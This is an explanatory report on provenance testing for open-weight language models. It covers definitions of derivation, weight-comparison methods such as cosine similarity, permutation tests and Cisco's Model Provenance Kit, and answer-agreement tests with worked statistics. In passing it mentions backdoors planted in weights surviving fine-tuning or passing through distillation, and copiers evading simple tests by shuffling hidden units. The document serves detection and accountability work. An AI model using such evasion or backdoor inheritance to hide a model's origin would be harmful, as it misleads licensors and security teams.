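# Testing whether one open-weight AI model was built from another: uses in licensing, research and regulation

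## What does it mean for one model to be derived from another?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such a model, train it further, rename it and release the result. Model provenance is the history of a model's weights, meaning which earlier model they came from, if any, and by what steps. The name on a release may not reflect that history, so researchers and security companies have developed provenance tests, which compare two models and estimate whether one was derived from the other.

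Inkling, a model that the American startup Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at a time, according to IBM. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and customers send their requests to a hosted service. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can use the model as they like, including for cyber attacks, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Many developers publish the weights without disclosing the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that such models drew more downloads than fully open-source ones for the first time in 2025, based on download logs from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

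Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, in large part because customising an existing model takes orders of magnitude less computation than training a new one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) cites a report that Meta used two clusters of 24,000 processors to train Llama 3. Most people who want their own model therefore start with one that someone else has trained.

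### Ways of making a new model from an old one

Fine-tuning is further training. The developer starts with the parent's weights and adjusts them using new examples, so that the model gives the desired responses a higher probability. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes this as starting from the parent's weights θ and minimising −Σ log p_θ(y | x) over a collection of prompts x and desired responses y, where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. The resulting weights, θ′, are the child's, and they are a somewhat changed version of the parent's.

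Several techniques with other names work the same way. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer leaves the parent's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model on a large new body of text, and in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers. A model can change extensively and still descend from its parent's weights. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor made its model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using continued pretraining, mostly on code, and then large-scale reinforcement learning (吴, 2026, *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua).

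Quantisation means storing each weight less precisely, so the new model keeps the original's weights in rounded form. A model of Inkling's size fills about 1,950 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. Pruning means deleting the parts of a network that contribute least, such as single weights, neurons or whole attention heads (the components that relate words in a text to one another). The new model keeps the rest.

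Merging combines the weights of two or more parents, for instance by averaging each weight across the parents, so the merged model descends from all of them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* leaves merging out because its trees allow each model only one parent.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike models made by the other methods, a student that starts from random weights inherits none of the original model's weights. Google trained two of its Gemma 2 models on the predictions of a larger teacher, according to company reports described in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). Developers also combine methods. Meta made the two smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 and then training the pruned models by distillation, so they have both inherited weights and a teacher.

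Longpre and colleagues measured how common each method is by having annotators trace the ancestry of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Fine-tuning on example responses accounted for 21% of downloads, continued pretraining for 16% and quantisation for 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times. Labelling such a model with only its immediate parent is truthful but omits its earlier ancestors.

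### A definition by descent of weights

Researchers define derivation differently. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it by "lighter customizations", including fine-tuning, quantisation and changes of architecture, and Nikolić and colleagues use nearly the same phrase. Longpre and colleagues require that a model take another's weights and then undergo training, quantisation or merging; they do not mention distillation. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts distillation as a way to produce a child model. Two reviewers using different definitions could therefore disagree about the same pair of models without either making a mistake.

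The networking company Cisco published its Model Provenance Constitution in April 2026 to settle such cases. It is a reference document that accompanies the company's testing software, the Model Provenance Kit. The Constitution treats a pair of models as related when a causal chain of weight derivation runs from one to the other, and as unrelated otherwise. Any of five conditions is enough:

- training of one model started from a trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of the other;
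- one model is a distillation of the other;
- someone produced one from the other by a mechanical transformation, such as quantisation, pruning, merging or a change of file format;
- the two are identical copies;
- some sequence of these steps leads from one to the other.

Nothing in the list depends on how much the later developer changed the model. This avoids a problem with the phrase "lighter customizations", since people can disagree about whether months of reinforcement learning count as light. It also means that derivation is a fact about the past. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL, stresses that a derivation either happened or did not, whereas resemblance between two models comes in degrees and may fade with each modification. A test measures the resemblance, and the tester has to infer the history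 from it.

Cisco also lists resemblances that do not amount to derivation, the most obvious being shared architecture. Cisco explains in its announcement of the Kit that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build their models from the same standard components, so the configuration file that describes those components cannot show whether anyone copied the weights. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads) as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so under the Constitution the two are unrelated. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are also unrelated, despite their shared name, because Meta trained each separately.

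Shared training data, training objectives and benchmark scores do not count either, nor does similar behaviour alone. A random seed fixes the random numbers used at the start of training, so two runs with the same seed and architecture can start from identical weights. A shared seed still does not count, because those weights are untrained and direct descent requires starting from a trained checkpoint.

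Cisco excludes so much for a practical reason. If sharing an architecture counted as derivation, a licensor could claim every model of the same design, and a security team would search for flaws in models whose development never involved the faulty one.

### Distillation and synthetic data

The most contestable part of the definition is how it treats models that learn from other models' outputs. Under the Constitution, formal distillation creates a provenance link, but training on synthetic data (text written by another model) does not create one by itself. Chang and colleagues confirm this, though they qualify it with the word "currently".

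It is hard to find a difference in principle between classic distillation and training on synthetic data from a teacher model. Suppose a model must predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at some point in a text. Let p_T(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and p_S(v) the probability that the student gives it. Classic distillation uses all the teacher's probabilities and minimises −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v), summed over every possible token. Training on synthetic data uses only the one token that the teacher generated and minimises −log p_S(v) for that token. The teacher generates each token with probability p_T(v), so over many samples the second quantity averages out to the first. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same target, but synthetic data gives a noisier signal.

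Developers filter synthetic text, mix it with human writing, and often use it for only one stage of training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase. 吴 adds that the company used this data for the first round of fine-tuning and that Inkling's architecture largely follows DeepSeek V3. Under the Constitution, neither fact links Inkling to a Chinese model. That seems reasonable for a model trained mostly on other material, but less so for a small model trained almost entirely on a larger model's answers.

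A model's name does not settle which models it was derived from. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text that its own R1 model had generated. The result is clearly derived from Qwen, since the weights came from a Qwen model. Whether it is also derived from R1 depends on whether one goes by the word "Distill" in the name or by the training method.

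Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, include among "Model Derivatives" any model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma. The terms expressly list training on synthetic data that Gemma generated as one way to do this. A model trained this way would be a derivative under Google's terms but unrelated to Gemma under Cisco's definition.

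A licensor who paid for the original training loses much the same thing whether a competitor copies its model's probabilities or its sentences, which is a reason to count both as derivation. But synthetic data is now so common that counting it would connect many models that share no weights. NVIDIA, for example, documents the use of Qwen models to generate training data for its Nemotron family, possibly including members built on NVIDIA's own weights. Security is one reason to count formal distillation. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially constructed backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) passed from teacher to student. Yet a given measurement may not reveal distillation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compares Llama 3.2 1B, which had a teacher, with TinyLlama, a model of similar size and the same architecture that did not, and both score 0.831 on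 one probe of how models represent truth internally. That is a single property, and nobody designed the probe as a provenance test.

Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data makes the boundary less clear and promises to revise the Constitution as methods change. For now, anyone who reports that a model is "derived" from another should say whether they mean inherited weights, distillation or training on outputs.

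### Publisher, data and control

People often ask where a model comes from when they want to know something other than the history of its weights. Suppose a Norwegian company releases a medical model called Fjord, which it built by fine-tuning a Chinese laboratory's published weights on questions and answers that an American company's model generated. A hospital in Kenya runs Fjord on its own servers, and nobody outside the hospital can see the hospital's data or update the model. Fjord's publisher is Norwegian, its weight provenance is Chinese, its fine-tuning data is American, and a Kenyan hospital controls the deployment.

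Which of these matters depends on what the hospital is worried about. If it fears that patient records will leak abroad, it should examine its servers and network connections, because the model's Chinese ancestry doesn't affect that risk. If it fears a backdoor in the original weights, the model's Norwegian name doesn't rule one out. Chang and colleagues point to experiments in which backdoors that researchers had planted in pretrained weights survived later fine-tuning.

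Fjord's weight history does not settle whether the Norwegian company broke a rule or whether the model is dangerous. Even though Fjord is a derived model, the Chinese laboratory's licence may permit exactly what the company did. A flaw in the parent may or may not have survived the fine-tuning, so someone has to examine Fjord itself to find out whether it is dangerous.

Mixed origins like this are common. The Saudi company Humain built its Arabic model humain-m3 on MiniMax-M3, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3*. The Nemotron family from the American company NVIDIA includes some models that started from Qwen weights, some that started from Meta's Llama weights, and some that NVIDIA trained itself.

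### Learning a model's parent

The simplest way to learn a model's parent is to read the publisher's statement, usually on the model card, the description released with the model. NVIDIA names the parents of its Qwen-based Nemotron models this way. But publishers often omit the parent, and repositories often do not check publishers' claims, so a card can describe a modified copy as "trained from scratch".

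A better source would be a record that developers keep as they work. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposed a machine-readable format for this in 2024, on the grounds that model cards are poor at tracing a model's ancestry. Chang and colleagues suggest a "model bill of materials" listing the starting checkpoints, merges, teachers, synthetic-data generators and licences, along with anyone who can still update the model after release. Such a record can include information that no test can recover, but it depends on developers to keep it and to be honest.

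When the statement is missing or in doubt, the model can be tested after the fact. The tester looks for a fingerprint, a pattern in the weights or outputs that tends to persist through modification, and checks whether the suspect resembles the supposed parent more closely than control models unrelated to the suspect do. Nikolić and colleagues describe the typical dispute, in which company A releases a model under a restrictive licence and startup B fine-tunes it but claims to have trained its own from scratch. A false positive could lead to a lawsuit against an innocent startup, while a false negative would let B keep the benefit of A's work. Cisco guards against false positives by treating doubtful pairs as unrelated.

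Companies and researchers, as well as licensors, need to know a model's ancestry. Cisco recommends fingerprints to companies that need to check a vendor's records or find a model's relatives after a security incident. Longpre and colleagues had to decide whether to credit each download of an adapted model to the adapter or to the developer of the original.

| Who uses the test | The decision they face | What a finding of derivation leaves open |
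|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Whether to pursue a company that released a similar model | Whether the licence applied and the company broke it |
| Security team | Which models to inspect, withdraw or retrain after someone finds a flaw in a parent | Whether the flaw survived in each descendant |
| Buyer | Whether to accept a vendor's account of a model's origin | Who hosts the model, sees its data and can update it |
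| Researcher | Whether to treat two models as independent, and whom to credit | Whether a trait they share came through the weights |
| Government | Whether a model falls under a rule about origin or modification | Whether the rule covers that kind of derivation, and whether the model is dangerous |

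## How do tests compare the weights of two models?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, because the parent already predicts most text well and the new examples require only modest corrections. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a free testing tool, cites earlier work showing that a model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers, barely change direction during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

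Two models that start from different random weights do not end up with matching weights, even if they learn to do the same things. Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, which are intermediate quantities that the layer computes from its input and then combines into its output. Swapping unit 12 with unit 4,000, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, does not change the model's answers. Ordinary training does not favour any particular order, so the random start largely determines which unit ends up with which function. Two separately trained models might both have a unit that responds to dates, but it would be in the same position in both only by chance.

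### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how well two lists of weights match is cosine similarity. For lists a and b, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers in position i, it is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they have no overall alignment.

Suppose that three of a parent's weights are (2, −1, 3) and that a fine-tuned child has (2.1, −0.9, 2.8) in the same positions. The products of the matching weights add up to 4.2 + 0.9 + 8.4 = 13.5. The square roots of each model's sum of squares are about 3.74 and 3.61, which multiply to 13.52, so the cosine is 13.5 / 13.52, or about 0.998. A model with (1, 3, 0.5) in those positions would have a cosine of 0.04 with the parent. Reordering the child's weights to (2.8, 2.1, −0.9) lowers its cosine to 0.06, so the tester has to pair each weight with its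 counterpart in the other model.

Unrelated lists of three numbers often have a high cosine by chance. The typical cosine between unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero is about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for half a million numbers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples about half a million weights of each kind. They found a cosine of 0.998 between a quantised copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the same copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

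### Why a score needs a baseline

Some parts look alike in every model. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, mostly have positive weights of similar size. The lists (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1.2), for example, have a cosine of 0.98 although neither came from the other. This problem was central to a 2026 dispute in South Korea. A score of 0.98 is therefore strong evidence that one model was built from another for some kinds of weight, and almost no evidence for others. The only way to tell which is to measure unrelated models in the same way.

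The same problem arose in July 2025, when an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the attention weights spread in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer curves. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about that number for days until someone compared it with the correlations for other pairs of models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derived ones. The accusers had measured those comparison values themselves. Huawei denied the accusation, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

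### Testing for independent training

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a baseline without control models, by shuffling one of the two models being tested. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are when both models started from separate random weights. Shared training data and distillation do not make models dependent in this sense, so two models could test as independent and still be related under Cisco's Constitution.

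The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models as they are.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, moving their weights along with them so that its answers stay the same, and measure again.
3. Repeat this T times and count k, the number of shuffled copies that resemble the other model at least as closely as the original does.
4. Calculate the p-value, (1 + k)/(T + 1).

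If the models are independent, the original order of one model's units is no more likely to line up with the other model than a shuffled order is. With 99 shuffles, the original is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth, so it ranks first, giving a p-value of 0.01, in one test out of a hundred on average. If one model came from the other, the units line up in their original order and shuffling destroys the match.

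The argument requires that the shuffled model's starting weights and training method treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. It requires no assumptions about the other model, so a licensor in a dispute can shuffle its own model and doesn't have to rely on what the accused company says about how it trained the other one.

Other researchers had rejected the plain distance between two models' weights as a measure because it was sometimes larger for pairs in which one model was derived from the other than for unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues also used shuffling to turn this distance into p-values and found that these separated the two groups, probably because each pair now had its own baseline.

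However, 99 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.01, and running millions would take a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues devised a faster version, which uses cosine similarity to pair each hidden unit in one model with its best match in the other. In a derived model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows that order and converts directly into a p-value. The tester does this for every layer and combines the results using Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values.

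Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the faster version gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest the software could represent. One of those descendants, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. When the tests compared Llama 2's weights with those of four unrelated models, including the first Llama and Open LLaMA, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

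As a harder control, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture (OLMo) and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Four tests, each run at four stages of training, gave 16 p-values. Only one was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. It came from a more robust test, whose p-value fell steadily from 0.81 to 0.027 at the last checkpoint. Four checkpoints are too few to show whether that decline was meaningful.

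Zhu and colleagues built the robust test because anyone can defeat the simpler ones by shuffling a model's hidden units after copying it. In most current language models, each layer has two sets of weights, called "gate" and "up", whose units must stay in the same order. The tester runs text through both models, pairs their units using the gate outputs, pairs them again using the up outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If one model was copied from the other, the pairings agree even after shuffling. The team has no proof that the resulting numbers are true p-values, but on 141 independent pairs the numbers spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should.

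This version also works on models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues tested every pair of layers in Llama 3.1 8B and its pruned descendant Llama 3.2 3B to work out which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. For older designs without gates, such as GPT-2, they first trained a gated substitute to imitate each model's original layer. The test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the original GPT, which was trained separately.

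A tiny p-value is evidence against independent training, but it does not measure how much of one model was reused in the other. Copying a few layers could produce a tiny p-value, and so could copying the whole model.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* combines several simpler comparisons in one free program and reports a score from 0 to 1. It first checks the two models' architectures by reading their configuration files, before loading any weights. If the architectures are identical, or belong to the same family and have matching dimensions, the Kit reports a "Confirmed Match" and bases its score on the configuration files alone. It uses the weights to decide the result only if it finds no such match.

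This appears to conflict with Cisco's own Constitution, under which a shared architecture does not show derivation. The documented rules would presumably give a confirmed match for the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random starts. Cisco reports that the Kit correctly separated Open LLaMA from Llama 2, so the screen must have found some difference between those models' files. Anyone using the Kit in a dispute should look at the weight score separately, as Chang and colleagues did in their study.

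The weight score combines five signals. Two of them use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token.

| Signal | What the Kit measures in each model | How it compares the two |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Cosines between the embeddings of selected tokens | Correlation between the two sets of cosines |
| Embedding norm distribution | A histogram of the embeddings' lengths | Cosine |
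| Norm layer fingerprint | All the normalisation weights, joined into one list | Cosine |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Correlation across layers |
| Weight-value cosine | Weights from corresponding layers, or a summary of them | Average cosine |

Embedding anchor similarity compares each model's tokens with one another before comparing the models, so it has the advantage of staying the same if the numbers inside every embedding are reordered. It is less clear what the weight-value cosine compares. Cisco's announcement describes a direct comparison of weight values, with a result near zero for independent models, while the Kit's documentation describes a comparison of statistical summaries of each layer. Summaries from unrelated models could be much more alike than their weight values, so the baseline for unrelated models depends on which description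 is right.

The Kit then takes a weighted average, S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is the value of a signal and wᵢ its weight in the average. A signal gets a larger wᵢ if it separated related from unrelated pairs more cleanly in Cisco's test. If the Kit cannot compute a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it drops that signal from both sums. A score above 0.75 is a "High-Confidence Match", a score above 0.65 and up to 0.75 is a "Weak Match", and anything lower is "Not Matched". The Kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer.

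In compare mode, the user names two models and gets the score with a breakdown by signal. In scan mode, the user names one model and the Kit searches a catalogue of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. It groups models into four size bands, scores only the candidates in that model's band and the neighbouring ones, and lists the closest three by default. This size filter could exclude a real parent. If a 3-billion-parameter model was pruned from a 70-billion-parameter one, a scan would never compare the two.

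Cisco tested the Kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, with 0.70 as the dividing line. It got 107 right, an accuracy of 96.4%. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* also reports a precision of 98.1% (the share of reported matches that were real), a recall of 94.6% (the share of real matches that the Kit found) and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.963. These figures imply that the four errors were three missed matches and one false match.

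Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes of architecture. Its examples are distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width, and rebuilding a model's vocabulary before further training on specialist text. Such changes would account for the missed derivations, but they are an odd explanation for the false match, and Cisco does not identify the two models involved. The Kit made no errors on ordinary fine-tuned or quantised models, or on models that another organisation had fine-tuned and renamed.

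The developer ran this test and used the same 111 pairs to set the weights of the five signals, so accuracy on new pairs is probably somewhat lower. One false match in 56 pairs is a rate of about 2%. At that rate, scan mode would produce two or three false matches when it compared an unrelated model with 150 catalogue entries. Cisco chose difficult pairs, so the usual rate may well be lower, but 56 pairs are too few to tell.

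Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to be more cautious because they considered a false accusation worse than a missed derivation. It reports a match only above an estimated probability of 0.90 and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. In their own test, which compared 15 models with 8 possible parents, it found all 13 true parents and made no false matches. It can also estimate the proportions in which parent models were combined to make a merged model. If a merge is a weighted average of its parents, any sample of its weights is the same weighted average of the parents' samples, so the tool looks for the proportions that fit best. For one merge with published proportions, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

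### Checking the step from parent to child

A method from the USENIX Security conference in 2026 uses both weights and answers. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, start from the idea that fine-tuning preserves some of what the parent learned and alters the rest, and that the two portions should add up to the parent. To isolate the altered portion, they build an artificial "evolution model" with the weights

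θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the supposed parent and child and θ₀ are the weights from which the parent's own training started.

The tester then puts the same questions to the parent, the child and the evolution model. For language models, Shang and colleagues used 50 questions from each of six datasets and collected five answers to each question. The parent's own network converts the answers into lists of numbers, and a small additional network combines the child's list with the evolution model's. The score is the cosine similarity between this combination and the parent's list. The team trained the additional network on known parent–child pairs and on pairs without that relationship, so the method needs labelled training examples.

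The method found 97% of true derivations in the Llama 3.1 8B family and 99% in the Qwen2.5 1.5B family, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. An older method that uses only the weights found about 80% of true derivations in each family, and wrongly flagged 33% of unrelated pairs in the Llama family and 21% in the Qwen family. Shang and colleagues report similar accuracy for Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma models, but they tested only 20 models across those four families, so a difference of one percentage point means little.

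The score also falls with each generation. In tests on image classifiers, it peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated pairs mostly stayed below 0.20. An examiner could use this to reject a false claim of parenthood, such as a developer's claim that a model's grandparent is its parent. The tests on language models used sibling models in place of grandparents, so their evidence is less direct.

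θ₀ is hard to obtain because few developers publish their random starting weights. Shang and colleagues could not get Meta's, so they used the finished Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point and treated its first fine-tuned versions as the parents. Their Llama experiment therefore tests descent from a particular fine-tuned model, and does not directly test whether a model came from Llama itself. They also argue mathematically that only true descendants can pass the test. The measured error rates are better evidence for this, because the argument assumes that the weight difference between unrelated models lacks the necessary structure, which is most of what they need to prove.

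### What the tester must have

All these methods need the weights of both models. A company can compare its own closed model with a suspect model that anyone can download. If the suspect model runs only on a private server, someone has to compel its owner to hand over the weights. Shang and colleagues assume that an official examiner would get them through a legal complaint.

The tester also needs a candidate parent. Someone who already suspects a particular model can compare the two directly, while everyone else depends on a catalogue of models. Cisco distributes its catalogue through Hugging Face and warns in the notes that new or rare designs may match nothing until it adds them. A scan without a match therefore does not show that a developer built the model from scratch.

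If a weight test finds no match between two models, one may still have been distilled from the other, or heavy modification may have weakened the traces of its parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a weight test designed to separate distilled models from fine-tuned, pruned and quantised ones.

### Which model came first

The cosine between models A and B is the same in either order, so a high score fits equally well whether B came from A, A came from B, or both came from a third model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish a fine-tuned model and its parent from two models with a common ancestor. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses finer patterns in the weights to separate models with a shared base from models that merely belong to the same series, but a shared base does not show which model came first. Chang and colleagues use release documents to determine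 the direction. Release dates also help, although a company can publish an older model after a newer one.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to infer which of two models is the parent, by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights away from the parent in unrelated directions. Suppose a parent is at (0, 0) and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. For each model in the disputed pair, the tester measures the cosine between the directions to the other model and to the witness, then picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

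Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families and correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. A variant of the method found the original base model in all 16 families. The researchers checked their results against family trees taken from Hugging Face's listings and model descriptions, so mistakes there would carry over into the results. The tester must also already know that all three models are related.

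The rule can fail if the two children moved in similar directions, or if the disputed child moved much less than the witness did. It can also fail if the witness descends from the disputed child. Suppose the witness is a fine-tuned version of the child, at (1, 1). The cosine between the directions from the parent to the child and to the witness is now 0.71, while the directions from the child to the parent and to the witness are at right angles. A tester following the rule would then mistake the child for the parent, so the tester needs an independent reason to think that the witness did not descend from the child.

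## How can a model be tested when only its answers can be seen?

A company can fine-tune an open-weight model and sell access to the result without publishing the new weights. Customers send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program query another) and get text back, as programmers do with Cursor's Composer 2. Nobody outside the company can compare the weights, so a licensor or customer who doubts what the company says about the model's origin has to rely on the model's answers.

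Some services report the probability of each token, while others return only the text (*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, 2025). Many also report how many tokens the customer's request contained, and Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, examined whether these counts could identify a model's family. Chen sent the same 30 texts to pairs of models and checked whether the two counts always differed by the same amount. This would happen if both models used the same tokenizer and one service added a longer hidden instruction.

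Chen set a threshold using 12 pairs of models, and it classified all 12 correctly. Of 12 new pairs, six gave no usable result because the services refused requests or left out the token counts. The other six included four pairs from the same family, and the method recognised only two of those four. Even a perfect match would mainly be evidence of a shared tokenizer, which unrelated models can also have. Tests based on the text the models write are stronger.

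### Counting matching answers

Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same unfinished sentences and compare the next token each produces. The next word must be hard to predict. Almost any model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there is uninformative. The team had five language models write openings of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", which could continue with "manuscript", "bones" or many other words.

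For a suspected parent f, a suspect g and T prompts, the agreement rate is

μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where xⱼ is the j-th prompt and 1[…] equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they do not. The test uses each model's most probable token. If a service picks its tokens partly at random, the tester can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent answer.

No value of μ shows by itself that one model was derived from another, because unrelated models often agree too. Among the smaller base models in the study, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts, while GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64%. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which should do the same kind of work as the suspected parent. For a French model that writes Python code, good controls would be other French models or other coding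 models.

Suppose that the tester uses 1,000 prompts, and that the suspect agrees with the suspected parent on 62% of them and with the closest control on 48%. A z-test compares this gap with the variation that chance would produce. If the two underlying rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be the average, 0.55, so

z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 6.3

With equal underlying rates, chance would produce a gap this large in the parent's favour less than twice in ten billion tests.

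The tester repeats the z-test for every control. Running many tests raises the chance that at least one gives a small p-value by luck, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m controls, the smallest must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. With ten controls, the limits run from 0.005 to 0.05. The tester reports a derivation only if every p-value passes. In the example, even the largest p-value, which comes from the closest control, is far below 0.005, so all of them pass.

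If nobody suspects a particular parent, the tester can start with a list of candidate parents and a list of controls. The test finds the model on either list that agrees with the suspect model most often. If that model is a control, the test reports no match. If it is a candidate, the test compares it with all the other models on both lists.

### Both rates come from the same prompts

The z-test formula assumes that the 62% and the 48% came from separate sets of prompts, but the tester used the same 1,000 prompts for both. The two rates are not independent, because the suspect is likely to match both models on prompts with more predictable continuations.

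A paired test handles this by ignoring the prompts on which the suspect matched both models or neither. Suppose it matched both on 400 prompts. It then matched only the parent on 220 and only the control on 80, which gives

z = (220 − 80) / √(220 + 80) ≈ 8.1

The evidence is stronger than the simpler formula suggested, but it could also have been weaker. If the suspect had matched both models on only 100 prompts, the paired z would be about 4.7. The result is clear either way, but the choice of formula could change a close one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* avoids this problem by basing its test on differences calculated prompt by prompt.

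### How accurate the agreement test is

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections that together had over 600 models, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights. The first had 10 popular base models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. The second had smaller models, including 57 base models, and 383 known parent–child pairs. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. In the second collection, the team inferred some parents from model names, descriptions or similar weights, so a few apparent errors could be labelling mistakes.

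With more prompts, the test found more of the real derivations but also produced more false matches. In the second collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because the z-test only checks whether the suspect agrees with one model more than with the others. Unrelated models also differ in how closely they resemble the suspect, and with enough prompts the test detects even small differences. A tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that a resemblance is real, but it does not show that derivation caused it.

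Precision rose to nearly 100% when the team named one suspected parent for each model in advance, but the wrong parents in that experiment were picked at random. A licensor usually accuses a company because the company's model already seems similar to its own, so false accusations would be harder to rule out in real disputes.

Some services charge for each request or limit how many a customer can send. To reduce the number of prompts, Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 random prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the candidate and control models. Using 500 prompts chosen this way worked about as well as using 3,000 random ones.

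### When the assumptions fail

The agreement test works only if a derived model still resembles its parent more than it resembles other models. In the study, the real parent had the highest agreement rate for 93% of derived models in the first collection and 89% in the second. Extensive retraining can weaken the resemblance until the test misses the derivation.

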